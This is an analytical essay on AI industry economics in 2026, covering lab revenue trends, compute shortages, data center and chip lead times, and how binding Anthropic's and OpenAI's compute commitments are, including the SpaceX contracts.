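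Each sale can still be profitable at lower prices. Freedom Bunker cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that a million tokens cost about $0.04 to produce on Nvidia's latest chips and $0.09 to $0.22 on custom ones, while OpenAI's average price on Ramp was about $0.42. But the compute bill is fixed, so a lab that expected rising revenue per chip has to sell far more tokens just to keep its revenue level.

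### Scarce compute and capped budgets

Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". Its purchases support this, as it paid extra for short-term compute, which a company with spare chips would not have done, and it expects to buy more. The shortage also affected customers, who complained in the spring of outages and usage limits. OpenAI had raised prices by up to 92 percent with GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026).

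By September the signs were more mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic cut the cost of a typical task by about 40 percent with its Opus 5.5 model and by about 25 percent with Fable 5.1. A seller that is turning customers away would normally keep its prices up. Anthropic attributed the cuts partly to greater efficiency, which lets the same chips serve more customers, but competition from OpenAI probably contributed too.

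The shortage is also partly Anthropic's own choice. Most of its compute went to research, and it could have sold more by doing less research. Its statement therefore means that it lacked the compute to do that research and also sell more. That is a good reason to want more chips, but it doesn't show how much more customers would have paid.

Many of those customers had meanwhile started to limit their spending. In the spring, companies had urged employees to use as much AI as possible, a practice called "tokenmaxxing", and Meta and Amazon staff competed on leaderboards. Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026). The Indian Express' *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then set monthly limits on coding tools, and that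 Walmart also introduced limits. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that most of the more than 50 business customers it spoke to now have AI budgets. Some allow $250 or $500 per employee a month, while Stripe and Workday allow about $2,000.

Some of the spring's revenue therefore came from usage that customers later decided wasn't worth paying for. EntelligenceAI, a startup that collected data on more than 2,000 companies using AI coding tools, found that only 18 percent of the companies' token spending led to products that reached users. Anthropic's 144 percent growth in the second quarter is a poor baseline for this reason, and some of the slowdown that followed came from customers returning to more sensible use.

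But the caps have not clearly reduced total spending. Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200 in October, according to Blake's *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (2026), but $200 a day is still about $4,200 in a working month. Among the top 1 percent of businesses on Ramp, spending per employee fell nearly 10 percent in August and then recovered, reaching a median of $10,200 a month in October.

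Anthropic's statement and the reports of spending caps can both be true, since Anthropic may lack compute at busy times while some of its largest customers have reached their budgets. But those customers won't spend more just because new chips arrive. Anthropic expects the last of its SpaceXAI capacity in December. If compute was the main limit on its revenue, revenue should rise soon afterwards without large price cuts.

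A compute shortage is much less likely to explain OpenAI's revenue. In the spring it told investors that it had secured more compute than Anthropic, whose caution it described as "underestimating how fast demand would arrive". Since then it has cut prices aggressively and still missed its revenue outlook.

### Signs of a full market

Growth in the number of business customers has slowed. In October 56.8 percent of businesses on Ramp paid for AI, one percentage point more than in September. After the September figures came out, Kharazian wrote that adoption seemed to be at the top of its S-curve, so further growth would have to come from existing customers spending more.

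Businesses could in principle spend much more on AI. The median business on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee a month, while the top 1 percent spend over 600 times as much and provide 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. Most of those heavy users are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. If other businesses spent a tenth as much per employee as the heavy users, the market would be many times larger, but so far their spending is growing slowly.

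Programming is the part of the market most likely to be near its limit. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and they were spending less than in the summer. Customer support grew from 0.8 percent of this spending in June to 13.3 percent in October, but Kharazian expects support teams to rely on cheaper models, so this growth may not replace the growth that programming provided.

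Anthropic's own figures look much stronger. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 30, up from about 950 a year earlier, and existing customers increased their spending about ninefold, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Because these figures compare whole years, they would stay high for some time after growth had stopped.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), about 100 million consumers, or 8.5 percent of weekly users, pay for ChatGPT, only slightly more than in the second quarter. OpenAI is trying to earn money from the rest through advertising, which brings in $3 billion a year so far.

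The evidence suggests that the market is not yet full, although one large segment is filling up. Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualized revenue of about $130 billion, while even the lowest estimate in the previous section implies $200 billion for two leading labs. Customers switching between labs explain most of the timing of each lab's ups and downs. Falling prices and tighter budgets are more worrying because they affect every lab at once.

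### How long a pause has to last

Two flat months are too few to show that the market has reached a limit, because similar pauses ended during 2026. Anthropic had a slow August and September, then a strong October. Business spending on Ramp was flat in the same two months, then rose just above its previous peak. OpenAI's weak period lasted longer, for most of the first six months of the year, but its revenue then grew by half in the third quarter.

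A rough calculation shows how much data a forecaster needs. Revenue that triples in a year grows 9.6 percent a month, and revenue that doubles grows 5.9 percent. If monthly growth typically strays from its trend by five percentage points, about as much as Anthropic's has since June, the number of months needed to tell two trends apart with reasonable confidence is:

months = (2 × typical deviation / difference in monthly growth)²

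The formula gives seven or eight months for tripling against doubling, but only one for tripling against no growth. One month is clearly too short, given the pauses that have already ended. The formula assumes that months are independent, but a popular or disappointing model affects sales for several months. A stall should therefore outlast at least two rounds of new models before anyone treats it as a limit, which takes about half a year with major releases every two or three months.

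Counting from the end of September, the evidence for a complete stall would become convincing around the end of March 2027, and the evidence for a slowdown from tripling to doubling around May. The six months needed to detect a stall is twice the detection lag in the example at the start. The December holidays may distort one or two of the monthly figures, as Anthropic has warned.

Because customers switch so easily between the two labs, their combined revenue matters more than either lab's own, with partner sales counted the same way for both. If the combined figure is still near $130 billion next spring, after new models, further price cuts and the arrival of Anthropic's new capacity, it will be hard to believe that the pause in growth is temporary.

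## How long it takes to build more compute

Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. By the end of March 2027, when it should be clear whether AI sales have stalled, the company will have ordered all the capacity it wants to have by spring 2028, and perhaps all it wants to have by that fall.

### From decision to use

A company that wants a new data center first needs land and permits. It can then arrange electricity, put up the building and order chips at the same time. Installation comes last because it needs all three. The total time is therefore roughly:

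lead time = site and permits + the longest of (power, building, chips) + installation

In most of the United States, the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, but the average wait for power is four years, according to figures from the property firm JLL and others in Lovely (2026), *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* Epoch AI allows another 150 days after the roof is on for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Once permits are in hand, a data center therefore takes about two years to complete on land that already has power, and nearly four and a half years on land with an average wait for the grid.

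Developers therefore look for places that already have a grid connection. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's site in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably use the substation of an existing Foxconn plant. Permits can still be an obstacle, and Lordstown has since banned any further data centers. Other companies generate their own electricity, usually with gas turbines next to the data center.

A chip factory, or fab, makes the processors, other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds them data, and a packaging plant joins the two. Cloud companies took about a month to get Nvidia's finished Vera Rubin systems installed and in production, half the time the previous generation took, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

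Delays are expensive once the chips have arrived. At Foxconn's prices, an owner has to recover $7.8 billion a year on a gigawatt of racks, so each month the racks sit without power costs about $650 million. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dean and Patel, 2025) argues that paying twice as much for power generation can be worthwhile if it comes sooner, because generation is only about 7 percent of a data center's cost.

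### A year for every tenfold increase

Larger orders take longer because they run into new shortages. A lab that needs a thousand chips can rent them within days, but one that needs a million may have to wait for someone to build the data center. Epoch AI estimated the lead times in 2025:

| What the lab needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | near zero |
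| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion, a span of four tenfold increases. Epoch AI's rule is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, which delays the first trillion-dollar cluster in its forecast from about 2030 to about 2035. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the same essay, Epoch AI also mentions eight months per tenfold increase and allows that the true figure could be four months.

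Actual projects have mostly been faster than the rule implies. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, finished its first Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, at a time when Epoch AI considered one to two years typical. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for data centers to reach a gigawatt, with Colossus 2 expected to be the fastest at 12 months. Colossus 2 was planned to have about 14 times as much compute as the first site, so SpaceXAI's build time rose by only about seven months per tenfold increase in compute.

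Epoch AI first expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, after four to five years of work, but later forecast that the first phase would open in January 2028. That is two to three years after the start, in line with the table's estimate for a very large data center. Big sites open in phases, so a lab can use the first building before the rest are finished.

Even chip factories can be built faster than the times in the table. In October 2026 the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors, announced another factory in Tainan that should start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. That is less than two years after the announcement, compared with Epoch AI's four to five years. But the factory will use an established process in a city where TSMC already operates, and the company may have begun preparing before it told investors.

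Anthropic's history allows another rough check. Its quarterly compute bill in late 2026 was running at about 90 times the 2023 rate, so by the rule its lead time should have grown by nearly two years. The table suggests that a lab of Anthropic's size could get chips in about half a year in 2023. If Anthropic could, its present lead time of 12 to 18 months is only six to twelve months longer, or three to six months for each tenfold increase in its compute bill. A lab's wait is shorter than its suppliers' because developers often start a site before they have a tenant.

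Lead times grow with scale, but probably at no more than half Epoch AI's rate when companies are in a hurry. Anthropic's newest orders do reach further ahead. It has reserved $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026).

### Shortages in 2026

Memory is the tightest part of the chip supply. SK hynix, a South Korean company that makes HBM, has said its memory is "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026). That includes orders still under discussion. Signed long-term agreements cover a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

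Customers have asked for more than twice as much HBM as SK hynix can supply, and a new memory factory takes at least two years, as 이승우 reports in *SK하이닉스, 'AI 고점론' 실적으로 깼다* (2026). SK hynix (2026) expects the shortage to last through 2030. SK hynix sells memory, so it has an interest in saying this, but its 80 percent operating margin suggests that buyers have few alternatives.

The memory shortage limits how many systems Nvidia can sell. In August Nvidia's customers expected their demand to double the next year, but the company thought it could supply only about 70 percent more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026). By November Nvidia had raised that figure to 75 percent. TSMC also can't package chips fast enough, although it expands its packaging capacity substantially every year.

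Broadcom is more worried about whether buildings will be ready. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that the company could "ship significantly more" chips but wasn't sure customers could install them in time, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). Broadcom expects to ship chips for about 30 gigawatts over two years, and Tan warned that some of them may not be running by the end of that period. Late memory deliveries and unfinished buildings could both delay them.

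TSMC's account is more reassuring. It sent teams to the United States to check on its customers' customers, and they found the cloud companies well prepared on construction and power. Both accounts may be right, because the cloud companies have built data centers for many years. Broadcom sells a growing share of its chips to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are only starting to arrange their own data centers.

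Power equipment is also scarce. In 2025, the three largest makers of gas turbines expected to sell about 100 gigawatts of generating capacity over five years, according to Dean and Patel. That averages about 20 gigawatts a year for all customers, while Amodei expects the AI industry to add 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027. The manufacturers could build more, but they are wary because they expanded for a boom in the early 2000s and almost went bankrupt when demand collapsed.

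Changes to grid rules might bring relief sooner. Dean and Patel cite a Duke study that found 76 gigawatts of spare transmission capacity for data centers that agree to cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. Anthropic has promised to reduce its use at peak times, and in June the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). New rules may come too late to help much in 2027.

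These delays make announced capacity a poor guide to what will open. SynMax, a company that tracks construction, counted nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 gigawatts, that were supposed to open in 2026. It now expects about 10 gigawatts to open that year. According to the construction software company Archdesk, the research firm Sightline Climate found that only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 were under construction. Both counts include many small projects, and the largest AI sites have probably done better. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that these sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. However, OpenAI's Abilene site, which Epoch AI had expected to pass a gigawatt in July 2026, seems to have fallen behind schedule.

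### Predicting demand further ahead

With a longer lead time, a lab has to predict demand further ahead, and errors in the growth rate compound. Suppose a lab knows only that demand will grow between twofold and threefold a year. If compute takes one year to arrive, the lab has to order enough for 2 to 3 times today's demand. If it takes two years, the range is 4 to 9 times, and if it takes four years, 16 to 81 times.

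Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that compute may arrive before the customers or after them. So far Anthropic has mostly ordered too little. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's explanation is that it bought the capacity well before demand surged.

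Investors can limit the damage by expanding in steps. Epoch AI argues that nobody will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once when the returns are so uncertain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met with disbelief when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next one. In that case, compute grows each year by a factor of:

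yearly growth = 10^(1 / (lead time + time to judge the results))

If investors need half a year to judge the results, compute can grow 4.6-fold a year with a one-year lead time, 2.5-fold with a two-year lead time, and only 1.6-fold with a lead time of four and a half years. Longer lead times could therefore slow the growth of compute even if every step paid off.

The assumption that investors wait to see what one expansion earns before funding the next is weak. Anthropic had ordered about 15 gigawatts for 2028 before it had 5 gigawatts running. Overlapping expansions like this keeps growth fast, but the lab has to order the next one before it knows what the last one will earn. Epoch AI also notes that better ways of predicting a model's economic value could let investors decide sooner.

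Suppliers have been more careful than the labs. SK hynix is building new factories earlier than planned, but it will install the equipment in stages, depending on demand and its finances. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 percent but left its investment budget for the year unchanged.

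### Which years are already decided

Nvidia's purchase commitments show how far ahead the industry has ordered. The company has agreed to buy $203 billion of components and manufacturing capacity in its fiscal 2028, which is almost the same as calendar 2027, and $92 billion in the following year.

Nvidia's sales should reach about $424 billion in the current fiscal year and grow 75 percent in the next, to roughly $740 billion. It expects a gross margin of 72 to 73 percent, so the goods it sells next fiscal year should cost between $200 billion and $207 billion to produce. Nvidia has therefore already committed to nearly everything it needs for 2027, though some of the parts will go into systems it sells later. At the same margin, $92 billion of purchases would support only about $335 billion of sales in 2028, less than half the 2027 figure.

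SK hynix has also settled prices and volumes with its main customers for all of its 2027 HBM, but its signed agreements for 2028 leave almost half of its total memory capacity uncommitted. New chip factories can't add much in 2027 either. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC's second Arizona plant won't start volume production until the third quarter of that year. Its chips will still need to be packaged and installed before anyone can use them.

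Broadcom is further ahead, and says it has secured enough supply to double its AI chip revenue to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and again to $230 billion in fiscal 2028. It plans to deliver 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs to Anthropic in 2026, 5 more in 2027 and possibly another 10 in 2028. Those 16 gigawatts would exceed what outside analysts expect Anthropic to have running from all its suppliers at the end of 2028. Either the analysts' figure is too low or some chips will sit unused until there are data centers to house them.

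A data center that takes the usual two years or so to build has to be under construction by about January 2027 to open before the end of 2028. A developer who could build as fast as Colossus 2 was built could start as late as December 2027. Buyers can therefore still add a lot of compute for 2028, but mostly at sites that already have power or are already under construction.

Nvidia would need another $111 billion of commitments to match its 2027 purchases in 2028, and its total commitments grew by that much in the latest quarter. If orders continue at that rate, much of its 2028 purchasing will be settled by about the time a stall in revenue becomes clear.

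### When a site gets its lab

A lab usually commits to a very large site long before it opens. Nvidia's guarantees for the 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio date from August 2026, and the site's nine buildings will serve OpenAI, with some exceptions, under 20-year leases. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reports that the first guarantee takes effect in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, when the first building is ready. That fiscal year begins in early 2028, so OpenAI's part in the project was settled at least 17 months before the first building was due.

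Lenders encourage early commitments, because they count on the tenant's rent for repayment. Without a tenant, a developer would have to find riskier money.

Cloud companies can wait longer before assigning capacity, because they have other customers and uses for the space. They may plan a data center for 2028 without knowing how much of it Anthropic will take. SpaceX assigned capacity even later, signing its agreements with Anthropic between May and October 2026. It expects to deliver all of the capacity by December, which would give Anthropic a lead time of at most seven months, because SpaceX had already done much of the building.

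An early assignment of a data center to a lab isn't always final, and some contracts let the lab withdraw before the building is ready. OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene after construction had begun.

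## Which commitments can be cancelled, and with how much notice

AI companies use "commitment" both for letters that either side can ignore and for leases that a customer must pay until they end. OpenAI was able to leave the Abilene expansion, but Anthropic will owe Amazon money until 2036 even if it stops using Amazon's chips. The table lists commitments from easiest to hardest to leave.

| Type of commitment | What a buyer owes if it no longer wants the compute | Example |
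|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | usually nothing | Nvidia and OpenAI, 2025 |
| Option | the fee for the option | a paid right to lease a second building |
| Staged deal | payment for each stage that meets its conditions | Anthropic and Nscale |
| Contract with a notice period | payment until the notice runs out | Anthropic and SpaceXAI |
| Take-or-pay contract | the agreed minimum | Anthropic and Amazon |
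| Non-cancelable lease | all the remaining rent | Anthropic's Broadcom leases |
| Chips already bought | the full price, less what the chips can still earn | hyperscalers' own data centers |

### How each type works

A letter of intent records that two companies intend to negotiate a contract. Nvidia and OpenAI signed one in September 2025 for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems went into service. Nvidia warned its shareholders that a final contract might not follow. Early in 2026, it agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's $110 billion funding round instead.

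An option gives the buyer the right, but not the duty, to take more capacity later on agreed terms. A lab that pays $20 million for an option to lease a second building, and then declines, loses the $20 million. Anthropic's agreement with AMD is partly like an option. It covers up to 2 gigawatts of chips, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, but sets no fixed sum. Anthropic expects to spend more than $20 billion if it takes all of the initial capacity. It can cancel the agreement itself only if AMD breaches it.

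In a staged deal, capacity arrives in blocks, and payment for each block depends on conditions. Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Such conditions protect the buyer if the supplier is late, but a lab with too few customers still has to pay for a block that arrives on time. SynMax expects only about a third of the data center capacity due in 2026 to open that year, and such delays may give a lab grounds to leave a deal it no longer wants.

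Some commitments are conditional on another company's decision. The Information reports that Broadcom will finance the production of OpenAI's chips only if Microsoft agrees to buy roughly 40 percent of them, so Microsoft could delay OpenAI's order by declining to buy.

A contract with a notice period lets the customer leave for any reason if it keeps paying until the notice period ends. These contracts often begin with a fixed term during which neither side can give notice.

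Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays the larger of two amounts:

payment = max(price of the compute used, agreed minimum)

If the minimum is $15 billion and the lab uses $9 billion of compute, it still owes the other $6 billion. CNA reports that Anthropic's contract with Google works this way and that its contract with Amazon has similar terms. If the minimum applies only to the whole term, rather than to each year, the lab can spend less in a bad year and catch up later.

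Non-cancelable leases are even less flexible, because the rent is for particular equipment. The tenant pays for the same racks until the lease ends, even if newer chips can do the work for half the price. If it stops paying, it defaults, and much of the remaining rent may become due at once. According to Reuters, Anthropic also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more.

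A company that has bought its chips has no contract left to cancel. It can use them, or rent them out or sell them at the market price at the time.

### Anthropic's totals

Anthropic's prospectus went through several versions in the fall of 2026, and the totals in circulation count different things.

| Version | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September draft | at least $518 billion | six suppliers, over a decade |
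| Mid-October draft | about $450 billion | cloud agreements, over seven to ten years |
| Public filing of October 26 | blank; outside estimates from $542 billion to $807 billion | depends on the estimate |
| Later amendment | $895.4 billion | commitments through 2045 |
| Amendment of November 10 | $900.9 billion | purchases and leases through 2045 |

The September draft described about 80 percent of its $518 billion as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. CNA's figures for the six suppliers show that this share comes from Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and Broadcom ($161.2 billion), which total $413.7 billion, or 80 percent. The other fifth was for SpaceXAI (up to $84.5 billion) and AMD.

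The mid-October figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. The drop from September's figure does not reflect any cancellation by Anthropic. The newer figure seems to leave out the Broadcom leases, since those leases and the four largest contracts the newspaper named would already total more than $450 billion.

The estimates for October 26 differ mainly in how many deals they include. The lowest, which UA.News takes from Fortune, counts $417 billion of agreements plus the TPU capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031. MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion also counts potential spending, and IBTimes UK cautions against reading that figure as a fixed liability.

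Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) warns against comparing the November total directly with September's, because much of the later spending runs to 2045. The 80 percent figure applies only to the September draft, so it can't be used to calculate a share of the $900.9 billion.

### What Anthropic can leave

The public filing gives the exit terms for each supplier, as Tom's Hardware reports. In the table, "breach" means a serious breach of contract that the supplier fails to fix.

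| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | about $161.2 billion | five years per lease | only on default |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only if Google commits a breach |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon commits a breach |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | on a breach, or for blocks not delivered |
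| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | on a breach, or if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | $34.9 billion if Lambda fails to secure its building in time; otherwise on a breach or missed delivery dates |
| AMD | expected to exceed $20 billion | from 2027 | only if AMD commits a breach |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice, after fixed periods |
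| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | not stated; payment depends on delivery and other conditions |

Anthropic can exit about $500 billion of these commitments only if the supplier fails in some way. SpaceXAI, which accounts for 15 percent of the total, is the only supplier Anthropic can leave by choice.

Anthropic has more room to cut when the commitments are measured by yearly cost. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. SpaceXAI accounts for $37 billion of that, because its large contract is spread over less than four years, while the other four run for five to ten. Anthropic could therefore cut more than a third of the yearly bill for these five deals by giving notice to SpaceXAI alone.

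But locked-in commitments have been growing quickly. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. It has since signed about $245 billion of new minimum commitments, including leases.

The November amendment shows when the money is due. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls in the twelve months to September 2027. That leaves about $381 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year, compared with run-rate revenue of $81 billion at the end of October. After 2030, the average drops to $30 billion a year.

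The longest-running commitments are probably largely for buildings. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in data centers that partners run for it. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* notes that this separates the commitment for the building from the commitment for the chips. Anthropic can then change chips without changing buildings, but when a five-year chip lease ends, it may still owe many years of payments for the space. Observer cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic has also made a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify the report.

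Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. That would be cautious if the forecasts are right, but they are the company's own, and Anthropic has signed most of these contracts since he said it.

### The SpaceX agreements

The agreements with SpaceX and its subsidiary SpaceXAI began much smaller. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to a passage in SpaceX's stock market filing quoted by Willison. SpaceX's final prospectus, in June, added that neither party could give notice during the first three months.

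By October the companies had amended the terms. The payment rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The fixed periods now end in January and March 2027. The notice period is still 90 days, as *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out, but Anthropic has to wait longer before it can use it.

Cape Fear Advisors puts the earliest exits in early April and at the end of May 2027, while Infobae puts them at the end of April and the end of June. They differ because Cape Fear Advisors counts the fixed periods as ending at the start of January and March, and Infobae at the close of those months. Even on the later dates, Anthropic is bound to pay SpaceX at most about $22 billion from December 2026. Once both fixed periods are over, leaving at any time would cost about $9.3 billion. Anthropic would pay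 the $120.5 billion if both sides kept going into 2029.

The timing suits Anthropic because evidence of a complete stall in AI revenue would become convincing around the end of March 2027, just as the second fixed period ends.

The freedom to cancel seems to be expensive. Google has a similar contract with SpaceX, paying $920 million a month with a right to leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*. That is roughly $4.50 per hour for each of about 280,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the typical $2 rent of an H100. Some of the difference reflects the shortage of compute in 2026 rather than the exit clause.

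In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts circulated on X. It said Anthropic would not extend the SpaceX contract beyond the middle of 2027. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pourrait abandonner rapidement son partenariat avec SpaceX*, Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the compute back but that he expected the opposite. He also said that month that Anthropic would most probably want another 10 gigawatts. Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice. Both the summary and Musk's prediction could be wrong, and the contract does not require either company to decide until 2027.

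### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI's total commitments appear to have fallen by more than half and then risen again. InfoCom's *Νέα συμμαχία στην AI* (2025) reports that Altman spoke that year of spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts. Reports in April 2026 put the total at about $600 billion, and by December it was about $750 billion.

The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion doesn't mean that OpenAI cancelled $800 billion of contracts. Much of the $1.4 trillion rested on letters of intent. That total also works out at about $47 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the cost of building a data center and filling it with chips. Partners would pay much of that cost upfront and recover it from OpenAI over many years. The later figures of $600 billion and $750 billion are what OpenAI itself has reportedly agreed to pay, so they are roughly comparable with each other but not with the $1.4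 trillion.

Less is public about OpenAI's rights to cancel than about Anthropic's. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which Altman has said won't come in 2026, so there is no public prospectus. The best evidence comes from its suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for roughly half of the $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to The Decoder. A backlog is revenue from signed contracts that a supplier hasn't yet earned, and American accounting rules generally exclude revenue that a customer could avoid by cancelling without a substantial penalty. If the cloud companies apply those rules strictly, most of what OpenAI has signed with them is binding.

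OpenAI has also added to these contracts. In 2025 it agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud services from Amazon, and it later increased that commitment by $100 billion. CoreWeave, another supplier, has told its investors that it sells most of its capacity under take-or-pay contracts. The leases for OpenAI's Ohio campus run for 20 years. OpenAI has disclosed no large contract with an exit like the one in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX.

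So OpenAI is probably less able than Anthropic to cut its bill on short notice. Where it has backed out, as at Abilene, it did so before the capacity was in use, which wouldn't help a lab that already has too many chips running.

### Microsoft's reversal

Microsoft is the clearest case of a large buyer changing its mind. In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two data center landlords. A month later they estimated that it had dropped about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over six months. They thought the main reason was its decision not to supply some of OpenAI's future training compute. In April Microsoft confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including $1 billion of planned data centers in Ohio.

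Microsoft could drop much of this at little cost because it hadn't yet signed a lease and could let preliminary agreements lapse. For leases it had signed, TD Cowen said, Microsoft cited delays to buildings and power as grounds for ending them. So a tenant may be able to end even a signed lease if the landlord is late.

The landlords also seem to have lost little. Google took over some of the cancelled capacity in Europe, and Meta took some in the United States. Part of the demand for AI had only moved to other companies, though investors had read the cancellations as a sign that it was weakening.

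Microsoft soon ran short of computing capacity. In October 2025 its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that she had expected supply to catch up with demand, but it hadn't. She expected the shortage to last until at least mid-2026. Microsoft turned to neoclouds, signing multiyear contracts worth $17.4 billion with Nebius and $9.7 billion with IREN.

A company that gives up a site can't get it back when demand returns, and a new one takes about two years even where power is available. This makes labs reluctant to cancel during a pause that may turn out to be short, such as OpenAI's in the fall of 2026. But if growth doesn't resume, each month they wait to cancel adds to their costs.

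### Who takes the loss

The owner of the chips can lose a lot when a lab leaves a contract. The owner of a gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks must recover $7.8 billion a year over five years. If the lab gives notice and leaves after two years, the owner still has about $23 billion to recover. It can try to rent the racks to a new tenant, but probably at a lower price if the lab left because demand had fallen.

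SpaceX played down this danger when staff at the SEC, the American securities regulator, asked in May whether it should have filed its Anthropic contracts. SpaceX answered that it was not "substantially dependent" on them, because either party could end them on 90 days' notice and it could easily find other customers, "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity", or use the chips for its own models. That was a fair description of the market in June 2026. But the argument fails once the shortage is over, which is when Anthropic is most likely to leave.

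SpaceX's exposure to cancellation has also grown. One customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. Anthropic will pay $9.3 billion a quarter at the full rate, and Google's contract adds almost $2.8 billion a quarter. Once the contracts' fixed periods end, SpaceX could lose both customers' payments, about $48 billion a year, within three months.

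A lab with a non-cancelable contract bears the loss only while it can pay. After that, the loss passes to lenders and to the suppliers that gave guarantees. Broadcom's latest guarantee could cost it up to about $43 billion, UA.News reports. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown too fast for the company to have a long record of stable cash flow, so lenders have little evidence of how it would cope with a change in technology, competition or regulation.

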